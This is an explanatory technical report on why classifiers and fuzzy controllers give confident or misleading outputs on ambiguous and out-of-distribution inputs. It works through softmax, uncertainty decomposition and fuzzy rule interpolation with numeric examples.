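# How Learned and Fuzzy Systems Fail on Unusual Inputs

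## How learned and fuzzy systems turn an input into an output

Neural networks and fuzzy rule systems are computer programs that base their outputs on how closely an input matches learned patterns or written rules. A neural network that sorts photographs gives each one a score for every category, using patterns extracted from thousands of earlier photographs. A fuzzy controller, like those in washing machines and subway trains, compares sensor readings with a short list of rules and blends the rules' outputs according to how well each rule fits. Both cope well with inputs that fall between known cases, which is a large part of their appeal. They can fail on inputs unlike anything in the training data or the rules, because the same arithmetic usually returns an output for those too.

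### A classifier trained on examples

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, using numbers that describe the input, called features. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of sorting a greyscale picture of two by two pixels, which has four features, into three classes (cat, chicken and dog). For each class, the classifier multiplies every feature by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the class's logit, a score that can be any number, positive or negative. The same design needs 7,840 weights and 10 biases to sort clothing pictures of 28 by 28 pixels into ten classes. A deep neural network first uses further layers to compute more useful features from the raw pixels, but it typically still ends with one logit per class.

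Logits are awkward to use directly, since they do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. Write o_j for the logit of class j and p_j for its probability. Then

p_j = exp(o_j) / Σ_k exp(o_k)

where the sum runs over all the classes. In the textbook's example the logits for cat, chicken and dog are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and dividing each by the total gives 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The preferred class is chicken. The classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its preferred class, is 0.69.

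The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Chicken's logit is 1.2 higher than cat's, so chicken is e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as probable, and adding 100 to all three logits would not change that ratio. The probabilities must also sum to 1. A classifier with only these three classes cannot assign any probability to "none of these", so when it is given a photograph of a teapot, it divides the probability among cat, chicken and dog, and sometimes gives one of them a high probability.

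Training sets the weights. For each labelled example, the training procedure computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. The procedure then changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over all the examples many times. If the picture shows a chicken, each step raises the chicken logit and lowers each of the other two in proportion to the probability its class received.

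In principle, this loss gives a classifier's confidence a definite meaning. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a photo too blurred to show whether the garment is a shirt or a T-shirt, with a 60% chance that it is a shirt. The expected loss is lowest when the classifier reports 0.6 for shirt and 0.4 for T-shirt, so training penalises reporting 100% for shirt. A classifier is calibrated when its reported probabilities match actual frequencies. Developers have to check whether a particular trained model is calibrated by testing it on examples kept out of training.

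The training distribution is the population of inputs, with their frequencies, that supplied the training examples. Developers want a low average loss over every input the classifier will receive, but they can only compute the average over the examples they have. This computed average is a good estimate of the one they want if future inputs come from the same population. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this condition the closed-world assumption and say most existing machine-learning models rely on it.

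Training has to rely on some assumption about how future data will relate to past data. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an absurd example in which the pictures stay exactly the same, but from tomorrow every "cat" counts as a dog and every "dog" as a cat. Nothing in the pictures could reveal the change. If the future can differ from the past in any way at all, no training method can guarantee anything about a system's future performance.

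### A fuzzy controller with two rules

This report uses "fuzzy" in the technical sense that the engineer Lotfi Zadeh gave it, although some writers apply the word to any system that works by degree of match, including neural networks. *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) starts from classes that have no precise test of membership. The class of animals, for example, clearly includes dogs and excludes rocks, but starfish and bacteria are less clear. A fuzzy set has a membership function, which gives every object a membership degree from 0 to 1. For the set of numbers "much greater than 1", Zadeh suggested a degree of 0.01 for the number 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. An ordinary set is the special case in which the only degrees are 0 and 1.

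Someone has to choose those numbers, and another person might choose different ones. Zadeh acknowledged this when he called the characterisation "precise, albeit subjective". Once the function is defined, the calculation that follows is precise.

A membership degree runs from 0 to 1, as a probability does, but it measures how well a term fits rather than how likely something is. Zadeh called the notion "completely nonstatistical in nature". If a room at 22 °C has degree 0.8 in the set "warm", the temperature is already known, and 0.8 is how well "warm" describes it. The classifier's 0.69 for chicken is an estimated probability, which one can test by counting how many pictures with that score are chickens.

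A controller for a room fan shows how fuzzy sets produce an output. It has two rules:

- If the room is cool, run the fan at 20% of full speed.
- If the room is warm, run the fan at 80% of full speed.

Let membership in "cool" be 1 at 15 °C and fall in a straight line on either side, reaching 0 at 0 °C and at 30 °C. Let "warm" have the same shape ten degrees higher, with its peak at 25 °C and its zeros at 10 °C and 40 °C. A reading of 22 °C is seven degrees from the peak of "cool" and three from the peak of "warm", so its membership degrees are 1 − 7/15 = 0.53 and 1 − 3/15 = 0.80. Each rule here has a single condition, so these degrees are also the firing strengths of the two rules, that is, how well the input matches their conditions. The controller then takes a weighted average of the two speeds:

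(0.53 × 20% + 0.80 × 80%) / (0.53 + 0.80) = 56%

This recipe belongs to a family known as Takagi–Sugeno–Kang (TSK) systems, after the researchers who proposed it. *MBGD-RDA Training and Rule Pruning for Concise TSK Fuzzy Regression Models* (2020) gives the general form. If rule r has firing strength f_r and output y_r, the output of the whole system is

y = Σ_r f_r y_r / Σ_r f_r

The firing strength of a rule with several conditions is the product of the degrees to which those conditions hold. If the second fan rule required the room to be both warm and humid, and the room was warm to degree 0.8 and humid to degree 0.5, the rule would fire at 0.4. (Zadeh's original definition of "and" takes the smaller of the two degrees, which would give 0.5 here.) A rule's output can be a constant, as in the fan example, or a linear formula in the inputs.

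*FRULER* (2015), which describes a method for learning such rules from data, calls the firing strength the "matching degree". It also notes that people find TSK formulas harder to read than the rules of the rival Mamdani design, named after the engineer Ebrahim Mamdani. The conclusion of a Mamdani rule is itself a fuzzy set, such as "fast". In either design, people can write the rules by hand or fit them to examples with an algorithm. Fitted rules depend on a training distribution, as a neural network does, while hand-written rules depend on the range of conditions their author had in mind.

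A fan with a sharp threshold might run at 20% speed below 20 °C and at 80% from 20 °C upwards. A rise from 19.9 °C to 20.1 °C, which nobody in the room could feel, would then increase its speed from 20% to 80%. Under the fuzzy rules, the same rise increases the speed from 49.7% to 50.3%. If the temperature hovers around 20 °C, or the sensor is slightly noisy, the threshold fan keeps switching between its two speeds. Adding thresholds would make the jumps smaller but more numerous. The two fuzzy rules produce the whole range of intermediate speeds, so no one has to specify a speed for 22 °C.

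The fan formula and the softmax formula both divide non-negative strengths by their total, so the resulting weights always sum to 1. Doubling both firing strengths would leave the fan at 56%, just as adding the same amount to every logit leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged. The division preserves how the candidates compare with one another but discards how well they fit overall. This does no harm between known cases, because at least one candidate fits well there. The fan formula is undefined only when no rule fits, as at 45 °C, where it divides zero by zero.

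### Inputs from a different population

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same population as the training examples, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines this using the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y. Test data are OOD if their P(X, Y) differs from that of the training data, which can happen in two main ways.

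Under covariate shift, the inputs change in appearance or frequency while the correct labels stay the same. In symbols, P(X) changes but P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input, does not. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on pictures of dogs sitting in front of grass. It is then given a picture of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, for which the correct label is still "dog".

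Under semantic shift, a system receives inputs that belong to none of the classes it was trained on. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. Their formal definition is broader and counts any change in P(Y | X), which would include a change in the name of a familiar thing, such as a soft drink that is called different things in different American regions. This report uses the narrower sense, as does *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which defines semantic shift as the appearance of classes absent from training.

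The dog in the raincoat has a correct label on the list, and a good classifier should still assign it. Every available label is wrong for the fox, so Yang and colleagues say that the model should make no prediction. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so an input can have both. An example would be a fox photographed at night, if the classifier was trained on cats and dogs in daylight.

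### Rare inputs and adversarial examples

An input can be unusual without being OOD. If a cat-and-dog classifier were trained on pictures from the web at large, one in ten thousand might show a dog in a raincoat. Another such picture would be rare but in-distribution, since a larger sample from the same source would contain more of them. The same picture is OOD for the classifier whose training dogs all sat in front of grass. Whether an input is OOD therefore depends on the population the training examples came from.

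Dive into Deep Learning suggests checking whether the input had a nonzero probability of appearing at training time. This matters because one standard correction for covariate shift weights each training example by its probability in use divided by its probability in training. A kind of picture that made up one in a thousand training examples but makes up one in ten in use gets a weight of 100, so the few examples available count for more. If the training probability was zero, the weight would be infinite, and there would be no example to apply it to. The same chapter mentions a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on a kind of picture missing from its training set, close-ups in which the face filled the whole image.

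The frequencies of different kinds of input can also change without any single input looking unusual. The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* lecture notes call this subpopulation shift and give the example of a mix that goes from half dogs and half cats to 90% dogs. They contrast it with domain shift, such as a move from photographs to clip art. Whether the extra dogs are out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the definition. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* defines OOD inputs as everything outside the set of in-distribution ones, so none of the extra dogs would count. They would count if OOD means "from a different population", but a program that inspects pictures one at a time could not detect the change. Developers also have only a finite sample of the training distribution, so they often cannot tell whether a missing kind of picture was impossible under that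 distribution or absent from the sample by chance.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to cause an error, whereas rare and OOD inputs arise in ordinary use. The usual method, as described in *GIT* (2023), is to take an image that the network classifies correctly and change it as little as possible while still changing the predicted class. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) defines an adversarial example for an input x and a classifier f as x′ = x + δ such that f(x′) ≠ f(x), where the size of the alteration δ stays below a small limit ε. The limit keeps the change imperceptible, so an adversarial example can look like an ordinary picture of a cat.

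Karunanayake and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, classify adversarial examples as covariate shift, because the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged. Karunanayake and colleagues place them closest to in-distribution data among covariate shifts and distinguish them by the malicious intent behind them, but they don't apply this distinction consistently. In their account of a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, a Tesla's vision system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They call the trailer a "natural adversarial example", although nobody had altered it to fool the car. Under this report's definition, the trailer was an unusual input regardless of intent.

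## Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

An ambiguous input fits two or more known classes or rules about equally well. An unfamiliar input resembles little or nothing in a system's training data or rules. For the fan controller, 20 °C is ambiguous because "cool" and "warm" both fit it to degree 0.67. A temperature of 45 °C is unfamiliar because neither fits it at all. For a cat-and-dog classifier, a blurred picture of something small and furry is ambiguous, and a picture of an aeroplane is unfamiliar.

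A system that answers by degree may give an intermediate answer for an ambiguous input but not for an unfamiliar one. For the blurred animal, a probability near 0.5 is the right output, and training moves the classifier towards it. Nothing comparable moves it towards 0.5 for the aeroplane, and even a flawless classifier can give a probability near 0 or 1 for an input that belongs to none of its classes.

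### An exact example with two classes

Suppose that each input is a single number x and that two classes, A and B, are equally common. The values in class A follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean −1 and variance 1. Those in class B follow one with mean 1 and the same variance. Since both curves are known exactly, there is nothing to learn from data. The probability of B is the height of B's curve at x divided by the sum of the two heights:

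P(B | x) = exp(−(x − 1)²/2) / [exp(−(x − 1)²/2) + exp(−(x + 1)²/2)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

At x = 0, midway between the two means, this gives a probability of 0.5 for B. At x = 1 it gives 0.88. Each increase of 1 in x multiplies the odds in favour of B by e², or about 7.4, however large x already is. At x = 10 the probability of B is within about 2 in a billion of 1.

Yet almost no data lie near x = 10. The combined density of the two classes is 0.24 at x = 0 and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ at x = 10. A value of 10 is very unlikely under both classes, but it is about 485 million times more likely under B than under A, and the probability depends only on that ratio. The formula therefore shows which of the two classes is more likely, but not whether the input belongs to either.

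Better training could not fix this, because the formula is already exact. It is also perfectly calibrated. Values near 10 are rare in this population, but all except about 2 in a billion of them belong to B. That calibration is not guaranteed to hold for a 10 from outside the population.

We can only judge whether the input belongs to either class by comparing them with a third possibility. Suppose that one reading in a thousand comes from a broken sensor, which returns any number between −50 and 50 with equal density. A reading of 10 is then almost certainly a fault, while a reading of 0 has about a 1 in 24,000 chance of being one. But if the broken sensor only returned values close to −20, a reading of 10 would more probably be an extreme member of B. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the probability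 that an input is OOD depends on how likely the other source was to produce it, so it can't be determined from the density of the training data alone.

### Vagueness, label noise, epistemic uncertainty and being OOD

Membership degrees measure vagueness. How well "warm" fits a room at 22 °C would change only if people decided to use the word differently, so taking more thermometer readings would not affect it.

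Label noise means that identical inputs come with different labels. Some of it comes from annotators' mistakes and some from overlapping classes, such as A and B at x = 0, where half of the inputs belong to each. Collecting more of the same data would only confirm this even split, but *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring another feature might help. If members of A were also much heavier than members of B, weighing each input could make inputs at x = 0 easy to classify.

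Epistemic uncertainty is doubt that comes from limited data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates it with a weather forecaster, who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may give 20% as a best guess from little data. More records would make the 20% estimate more reliable, but they wouldn't help a forecaster who already knows that the chance is 50%.

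Whether an input is OOD depends on the population it came from, not on how much doubt there is about it. A reading of 10 from the broken sensor is OOD, yet there is no epistemic uncertainty, because the formula for P(B | x) is exact, and hardly any label uncertainty, because B gets almost all the probability. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion by imagining a cat-and-dog classifier with unlimited training data. There would be no doubt about its weights, but an aeroplane would still be OOD. They also explain that a real classifier could be confident about an aeroplane, because it learns the features that separate cats from dogs, and an aeroplane may have some of the features that count towards "dog".

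*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses the term "ontological uncertainty" for doubt about whether the list of classes is adequate.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* treats epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about quantities within a chosen frame of variables and categories. If a classifier is unsure whether a picture of a fox shows a cat or a dog, its uncertainty is still within that frame. Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando likewise argue in *Position* that uncertainty about the domain should be counted as a separate source.

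### Pictures on which people disagree

Graded outputs should do well on ambiguous inputs, which can be tested by comparing them with human judgements. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) makes this comparison using CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. The researchers paid 2,571 people to sort the 10,000 test pictures and collected 511,400 judgements, about 51 per picture. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, records how people's answers divide among the classes. For example, if 30 people call a picture a cat and 21 call it a dog, CIFAR-10H gives it 0.59 for cat and 0.41 for dog, whereas the original dataset labels it only "cat".

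Networks trained in the usual way, with one label per picture, did not reproduce these divisions well. Even when a network's top guess matched the human one, its probabilities for the other classes could differ systematically from people's. Peterson and colleagues then trained eight network designs on the human distributions and tested them on pictures not used in training. These networks divided probability among the classes much more like people did. Compared with networks trained on single labels, they were far less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

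The probabilities improved more than the top guesses did. On the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10's ordinary training set, used here as test data, accuracy rose only from 83.5% to 84.5%, while the average loss fell from 0.7 to 0.5. Other ways of softening the labels matched human uncertainty less closely, so the content of the human answers mattered as well as their softness.

Later work on larger photographs found a looser match between network uncertainty and human disagreement. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a set of labels from several annotators per picture. They ranked the pictures by annotator disagreement and compared this ranking with those from 18 methods of estimating a network's uncertainty. Nearly all the rank correlations fell between 0.37 and 0.46, where 0 means no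 relation and 1 means the same order. Ties in the human data make a correlation of 1 impossible, and nobody knows the highest achievable value. These results show that graded outputs reflect human disagreement, but only roughly when the network hasn't been trained on human distributions.

People also disagree about labels for more than one reason. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people's answers vary. When people can't tell whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, the animal is still one or the other, but the image has too few pixels to tell which. Many ImageNet photographs instead show several objects, so more than one label is correct even if the viewer can identify everything in the picture. Li and colleagues found higher uncertainty on these photographs than on other ImageNet pictures, even though the photographs with several objects come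 from the training distribution. A softmax classifier has to divide its probability between labels in both situations, so an output of 0.5 for each of two labels does not show whether the picture contains one blurred object or two clear ones.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

An even division between two classes can also result from ignorance. A single set of probabilities cannot distinguish a well-established 50% from a wild guess of 50%, but several models fitted to the same task might, because they have less reason to agree on a guess. The usual calculation measures uncertainty by entropy:

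H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have half each. To apply it to several models, one first averages their probabilities and takes the entropy of the average, which is the total uncertainty. The average of the models' separate entropies is the aleatoric part, named after the Latin word for dice and meant to capture chance in the data. What remains is the epistemic part:

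epistemic = H(average prediction) − average of the models' entropies

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives this as the approximation for an ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task. In its exact form, the epistemic part is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters, or how much one would expect to learn about the parameters by seeing the label. The following values are for two models that each give a probability for "dog" when the only alternative is "cat".

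| Probabilities of "dog" | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average prediction is 0.5 in both of the top rows, so the total uncertainty is the same. When both models predict 0.5, this suggests that the picture itself is ambiguous. When one predicts 0.9 and the other 0.1, they disagree, and more data might show which is right. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) explains that separating the two kinds of uncertainty is useful in practice because more data will not help where the uncertainty is mainly aleatoric.

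An unfamiliar input produces the bottom row if the models happen to agree on it. For example, two models might estimate the formula for classes A and B slightly differently, with 1.8x and 2.2x in place of 2x. At x = 1 they give B probabilities of 0.86 and 0.90. At x = 10, where neither has any data, both probabilities are within 2 in 100 million of 1, so the models almost completely agree. Epistemic uncertainty computed this way rises on unfamiliar inputs only if the models extrapolate differently.

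### Objections to the split

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to mean too many different things. "Aleatoric" can refer to the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the uncertainty a model would keep after unlimited data, or the average entropy in the formula above. These quantities can all differ. The formula's two parts only estimate how much uncertainty would remain after unlimited data and how much that data would remove, and the estimates can be far off when there are few observations.

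An estimate of epistemic uncertainty can be far from the amount of uncertainty that more data would remove. Suppose a coin has never been tossed and every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The prediction is then 50% heads, with a total uncertainty of 1 bit. Averaging the entropy over all the possible biases gives an aleatoric part of 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits as epistemic. But endless tossing would remove none of the uncertainty about the next toss if the coin is fair, and all of it if the coin always lands heads. The 0.28 bits is a sensible average over such possibilities, but it can be badly wrong for a particular coin. Bickford Smith and colleagues found errors of this sort even in simple models that they could solve exactly, though the errors shrank as the number of observations grew.

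The coin also illustrates an objection that *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reports from earlier work, that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. Someone who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances, has 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, while someone who knows nothing about it has only 0.28 bits. The paper favors a version that uses variances instead of entropies and says it avoids the problem. For this coin, though, the variance is also higher for the person who knows more, at 1/4 compared with 1/12.

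Young (2026), in the preprint *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues against the idea that epistemic uncertainty is whatever more training data would remove. In Young's example, every training input is 0 and its label is a fair coin flip. For an input of 1, the label always equals a hidden bit, which does not affect the labels at 0. A model predicting the label at 1 therefore has 1 bit of uncertainty. According to the formula, all of it is epistemic, since anyone who knew the hidden bit would have none. A million more training examples would not reduce this uncertainty, but a single label collected at 1 would remove it.

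Young accepts that the definition and the formula agree if "more data" includes data from elsewhere, but points out that in practice people use the definition to decide whether to collect more data of the same kind. The result matters for unfamiliar inputs because it separates uncertainty that a larger sample would remove from uncertainty that only a different sample would remove. Real cases often lie in between. If one training example in ten thousand had an input of 1, the uncertainty would eventually shrink as the sample grew, but a few hundred examples would barely reduce it.

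The two parts are also hard to separate in practice. Mucsányi and colleagues computed both for every ImageNet test picture, using twelve methods that yield a spread of predictions. The rank correlations between the parts were 0.78 to 0.99, so pictures with a high aleatoric score nearly always had a high epistemic one too. Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has fewer examples of the ambiguous kinds of picture, but they estimated this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less for a related way of splitting the uncertainty. They reduced the correlation to 0.15 by using a separate measure for each part instead of a single formula. They measured doubt between classes by an ordinary classifier's uncertainty, and unfamiliarity by the distance between a picture's internal features and those of the training classes.

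Part of the problem may be the small number of models. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that a finite ensemble cannot produce some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two models give "dog" an average probability of 0.9. They disagree most when one gives 1.0 and the other 0.8, which yields 0.36 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.11 of epistemic. With ten models, nine could give 1.0 and one could give 0. The average would be the same, but all 0.47 bits would be epistemic. Christensen and colleagues find that larger ensembles reduce the problem. Young, however, proves for two idealised kinds of training that disagreement between models reflects the training procedure rather than the true epistemic uncertainty.

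### The case for keeping it

The split has proved useful for choosing which examples to label next. Bickford Smith and colleagues report that choosing by the epistemic score works better than choosing by total entropy, even in set-ups where total entropy better predicts how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. They suggest this is because the score tracks what the next few labels will reveal about the model's parameters, which is what matters when labels arrive a few at a time. They would still replace the two-way split with a calculation that starts from a particular decision, the consequences of getting it wrong and the data one could collect.

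Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, offer a more theoretical defence. They begin with a rule for scoring predictions and derive the two parts from it. Under the logarithmic rule, one draws a label from the model's own prediction and charges minus the logarithm of that label's true probability. The average charge over all the models then divides exactly into three terms:

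expected charge = bias + epistemic + aleatoric

The last two terms are the ones in the entropy formula. Other scoring rules yield other published measures, including variance-based ones, so Alamri and colleagues regard the competing definitions as consequences of different scoring rules rather than contradictions. They also cite a 2026 paper in which Sale and colleagues defend the distinction itself and attribute its problems to the current mathematics.

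This answers the objection that the formula is arbitrary, but the derivation adds a term, the bias, that the usual split leaves out. The bias measures how far the models' average prediction is from the true probabilities, so one cannot compute it from the models alone. Suppose two models both give "cat" a probability of 0.99 for a picture of a dog in a raincoat. Their aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together come to 0.08 bits, but the bias is infinite because the true probability of "cat" is zero.

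## Fuzzy rules on inputs the rules do not cover

A fuzzy rule covers an input if it fires with a strength above zero for that input. The fan controller's two rules together cover temperatures between 0 °C and 40 °C. A rule base is dense if its rules cover the whole input range and sparse if they leave gaps. Triangular fuzzy sets can leave obvious gaps because their membership falls to zero. Bell-shaped sets never reach zero, so a system that uses them returns an answer for every input, even when every rule fits very badly.

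### When no rule fires

Hsiao, Chen and Lee (1998), in *A new interpolative reasoning method in sparse rule-based systems*, describe a standard example of a gap, which they credit to Mizumoto and Zimmermann. A classifier judges the ripeness of tomatoes by their colour, using two rules:

- If a tomato is red, then it is ripe.
- If a tomato is green, then it is unripe.

The classifier reaches no conclusion for a yellow tomato, because the fuzzy set "yellow" does not overlap with "red" or "green". Most people would guess that the tomato is half ripe, but ordinary fuzzy inference only combines rules that fire, and none fires here. In a TSK system, the weighted average becomes 0/0, as it does for the fan at 45 °C.

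The output may give no sign that an input is close to a gap. Between 30 °C and 40 °C only the fan's "warm" rule fires, so its strength cancels out of the average. At 39 °C the strength is only 0.07, but (0.07 × 80%) / 0.07 is still 80%. The fan therefore runs at 80% until the temperature reaches 40 °C, where no rule fires and the formula divides zero by zero.

When no rule applies to an input, a widely used fuzzy-logic toolbox outputs the midpoint of the allowed range, according to MathWorks' *evalfisOptions* documentation. If the fan's speed can range from 0% to 100%, it would run at 80% at 39.9 °C and at 50% at 45 °C, so it would slow down as the room got hotter. The toolbox also displays a warning by default, which the user can turn into an error or switch off.

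The substitute value can also look like a real answer. In *issue with the output*, a question on the company's user forum, a system named "PimaIndians" has glucose as one of its inputs. Another input had the value 2 when its range ended at 1, no rule fired, and the output was 0.5. If that output is a score from 0 to 1, a borderline patient could get the same number. Only the separate warning distinguishes the two cases, but a reply in *Getting Error/ warning for Fuzzy logic*, another forum page, suggests setting the diagnostic messages to "none". The same reply suggests better remedies, such as making sure the rules cover the whole input space. Its suggestion to limit inputs to their permitted range is riskier, since a reading of 900 °C from a broken thermometer would then be changed to a plausible temperature for a hot day.

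A committee draft of IEC 1131-7, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for fuzzy control, lets the programmer choose whether the controller returns a fixed default value or leaves its output unchanged when no rule fires. In the draft's example, a valve controlled by temperature and pressure closes by default. Whether closing is safe depends on the plant, but an engineer can choose the default in advance.

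If a fuzzy controller keeps its last output when no rule applies, that output depends on earlier inputs. NI's *Undefined Input Term Intervals*, a page in the LabVIEW manual, calls this hysteresis. Suppose a fan runs at 20% when the room is "cool" (12 °C to 18 °C) and at 80% when it is "warm" (22 °C to 28 °C). Neither set covers 20 °C, so at that temperature the fan would stay at 20% if the room had been warming up and at 80% if it had been cooling down.

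A designer can also close the gaps at the ends of the range by extending the outermost sets indefinitely. In the IEC draft, membership beyond a set's last defined point keeps the value it had there. The example's "hot" set reaches 1 at 27 degrees, so a reading of 900 degrees also has a membership of 1. Some rule now fires at every temperature, so the "no rule fired" warning never appears. This is harmless if extreme heat calls for the same response as 27 degrees, but it hides a faulty sensor.

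### Interpolating between rules

Kóczy and Hirota (1993), in *Approximate reasoning by linear rule interpolation and general approximation*, proposed a way to fill gaps between rules using the neighbouring rules. They wanted rule bases to be sparse because large ones required too much computing. They assumed that if an input lies a certain fraction of the way between two rules' conditions, the answer lies the same fraction of the way between their conclusions.

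To apply this to the tomato, suppose colour runs from 0 (green) to 10 (red) and ripeness from 0 to 100. Each fuzzy set is a triangle with a left end, a peak and a right end. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Rule or input | Colour | Ripeness |
|---|---|---|
| Green means unripe | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 10, 20 |
| Red means ripe | 8, 9, 10 | 80, 90, 100 |
| Yellow tomato | 3, 4, 5 | to be found |

The calculation starts with the left ends. Yellow's left end is 3 units from green's and 5 from red's. The nearer rule should count for more, so the weight of each rule is the distance to the other one:

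(5 × 0 + 3 × 80) / (5 + 3) = 30

The same calculation gives 50 for the right end and 40 for the peak, so the yellow tomato's ripeness is a triangle from 30 to 50, which means the tomato is a little less than half ripe. The full method repeats the calculation at every membership level between 0 and 1. It needs a rule on each side of the input, so it could not handle a purple tomato beyond red on the scale.

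The result is not always a sensible fuzzy set. In an example that Hsiao and colleagues discuss, one rule maps the triangle (0, 5, 6) to (0, 2, 4) and another maps (11, 13, 14) to (10, 11, 13). For the input (7, 8, 9), the formulas give a left end of 6.4 and a right end of 7.4 but a peak of 5.4, so the value that should fit best lies outside the set's base. This can happen because the formulas calculate each level separately, with its own distances. Hsiao and colleagues instead derive the peak from the slopes of the triangles, which puts it at 6.6.

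Li, Qu and colleagues (2016), in *TSK Inference with Sparse Rule Bases*, extended interpolation to TSK systems. They replaced the usual matching degree with a similarity score that stays above zero even when an input and a rule do not overlap. The score shrinks with distance, mainly through the factor

1 − 1 / (1 + exp(5 − n d))

where d is the distance between the centres of the input and the rule's set, as a fraction of the whole input range, and n controls how quickly the factor falls. If a rule has two conditions, its firing strength is the smaller of its two scores. The output is then the ordinary weighted average, except that every rule contributes to it.

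The extended method's output can depend heavily on n. For the fan with the narrower triangular sets, peaks at 15 °C and 25 °C, and an input range from 0 °C to 50 °C, neither rule fires in the ordinary sense at 21 °C. The extended method gives a speed of 51% if n is 20 and 71% if n is 60, the two ends of the interval that Li, Qu and colleagues recommend. A straight line between the two peaks would give 56%. The two rules contain no information about which of these speeds is best.

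An interpolated answer is therefore a guess, and its quality depends on why the gap exists. If an engineer removed a rule because its neighbours could reproduce it, interpolation will roughly recover the rule's output. Li, Qu and colleagues tested their method in this situation by building 49 rules for a smooth mathematical function of two inputs, then removing some of the less important ones by hand. They left incomplete data for later work. If a gap exists because nobody knew what happens there, the same arithmetic gives an equally precise answer with nothing to support it. For example, some tomato varieties are yellow when fully ripe, so the answer of 40 out of 100 would be wrong for them.

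### Gaussian sets always give an answer

Many fuzzy systems that learn from data use Gaussian sets. The membership of x in a set with centre m and width σ is exp(−(x − m)²/2σ²), which becomes tiny far from the centre but never reaches zero. Multiplying the memberships of a rule's conditions adds up their exponents. Write Z_r for the sum of the exponents in rule r. Cui, Wu and Xu (2021), in *Curse of Dimensionality for TSK Fuzzy Neural Networks*, point out that the rule's share of the weighted average is then

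exp(Z_r) / Σ_i exp(Z_i)

This is the softmax formula with Z_r in place of the logit, so the weights again depend only on the differences between the Z values, not on how well any rule fits.

The effect is easiest to see with one input and two rules, A centred at 0 and B at 10, both with a width of 2. At x = 5, each rule fires at 0.044 and gets a weight of 0.5. At x = 30, ten widths from the nearer centre, B fires at about 2 × 10⁻²² and A at about 10⁻⁴⁹. Neither rule fits this input in practice, but B's weight is within 10⁻²⁷ of 1.

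B's weight in the average is even higher at x = 30 than at its own centre, x = 10. At x = 10, B fires at full strength, but A still has about 4 parts in a million of the total weight. With equal widths, the odds in favour of B are exp(2.5x − 12.5), so they keep growing as x increases. The two bell-curve classes in the previous section behaved the same way for the same reason.

Unequal widths produce a stranger result. Suppose A's width is 4 and B's is still 2.

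| x | Firing strength of A | Firing strength of B | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.50 |
| 30 | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻²² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

B has the larger weight between about 6.7 and 20. Beyond 20, A has the larger weight again, although its centre is farther away, because the formula measures each distance in units of that rule's width. An input of 30 is 7.5 widths from A's centre and 10 widths from B's. A broad rule on one side of the input range can therefore determine the output far out on the other side, which its designer probably never intended.

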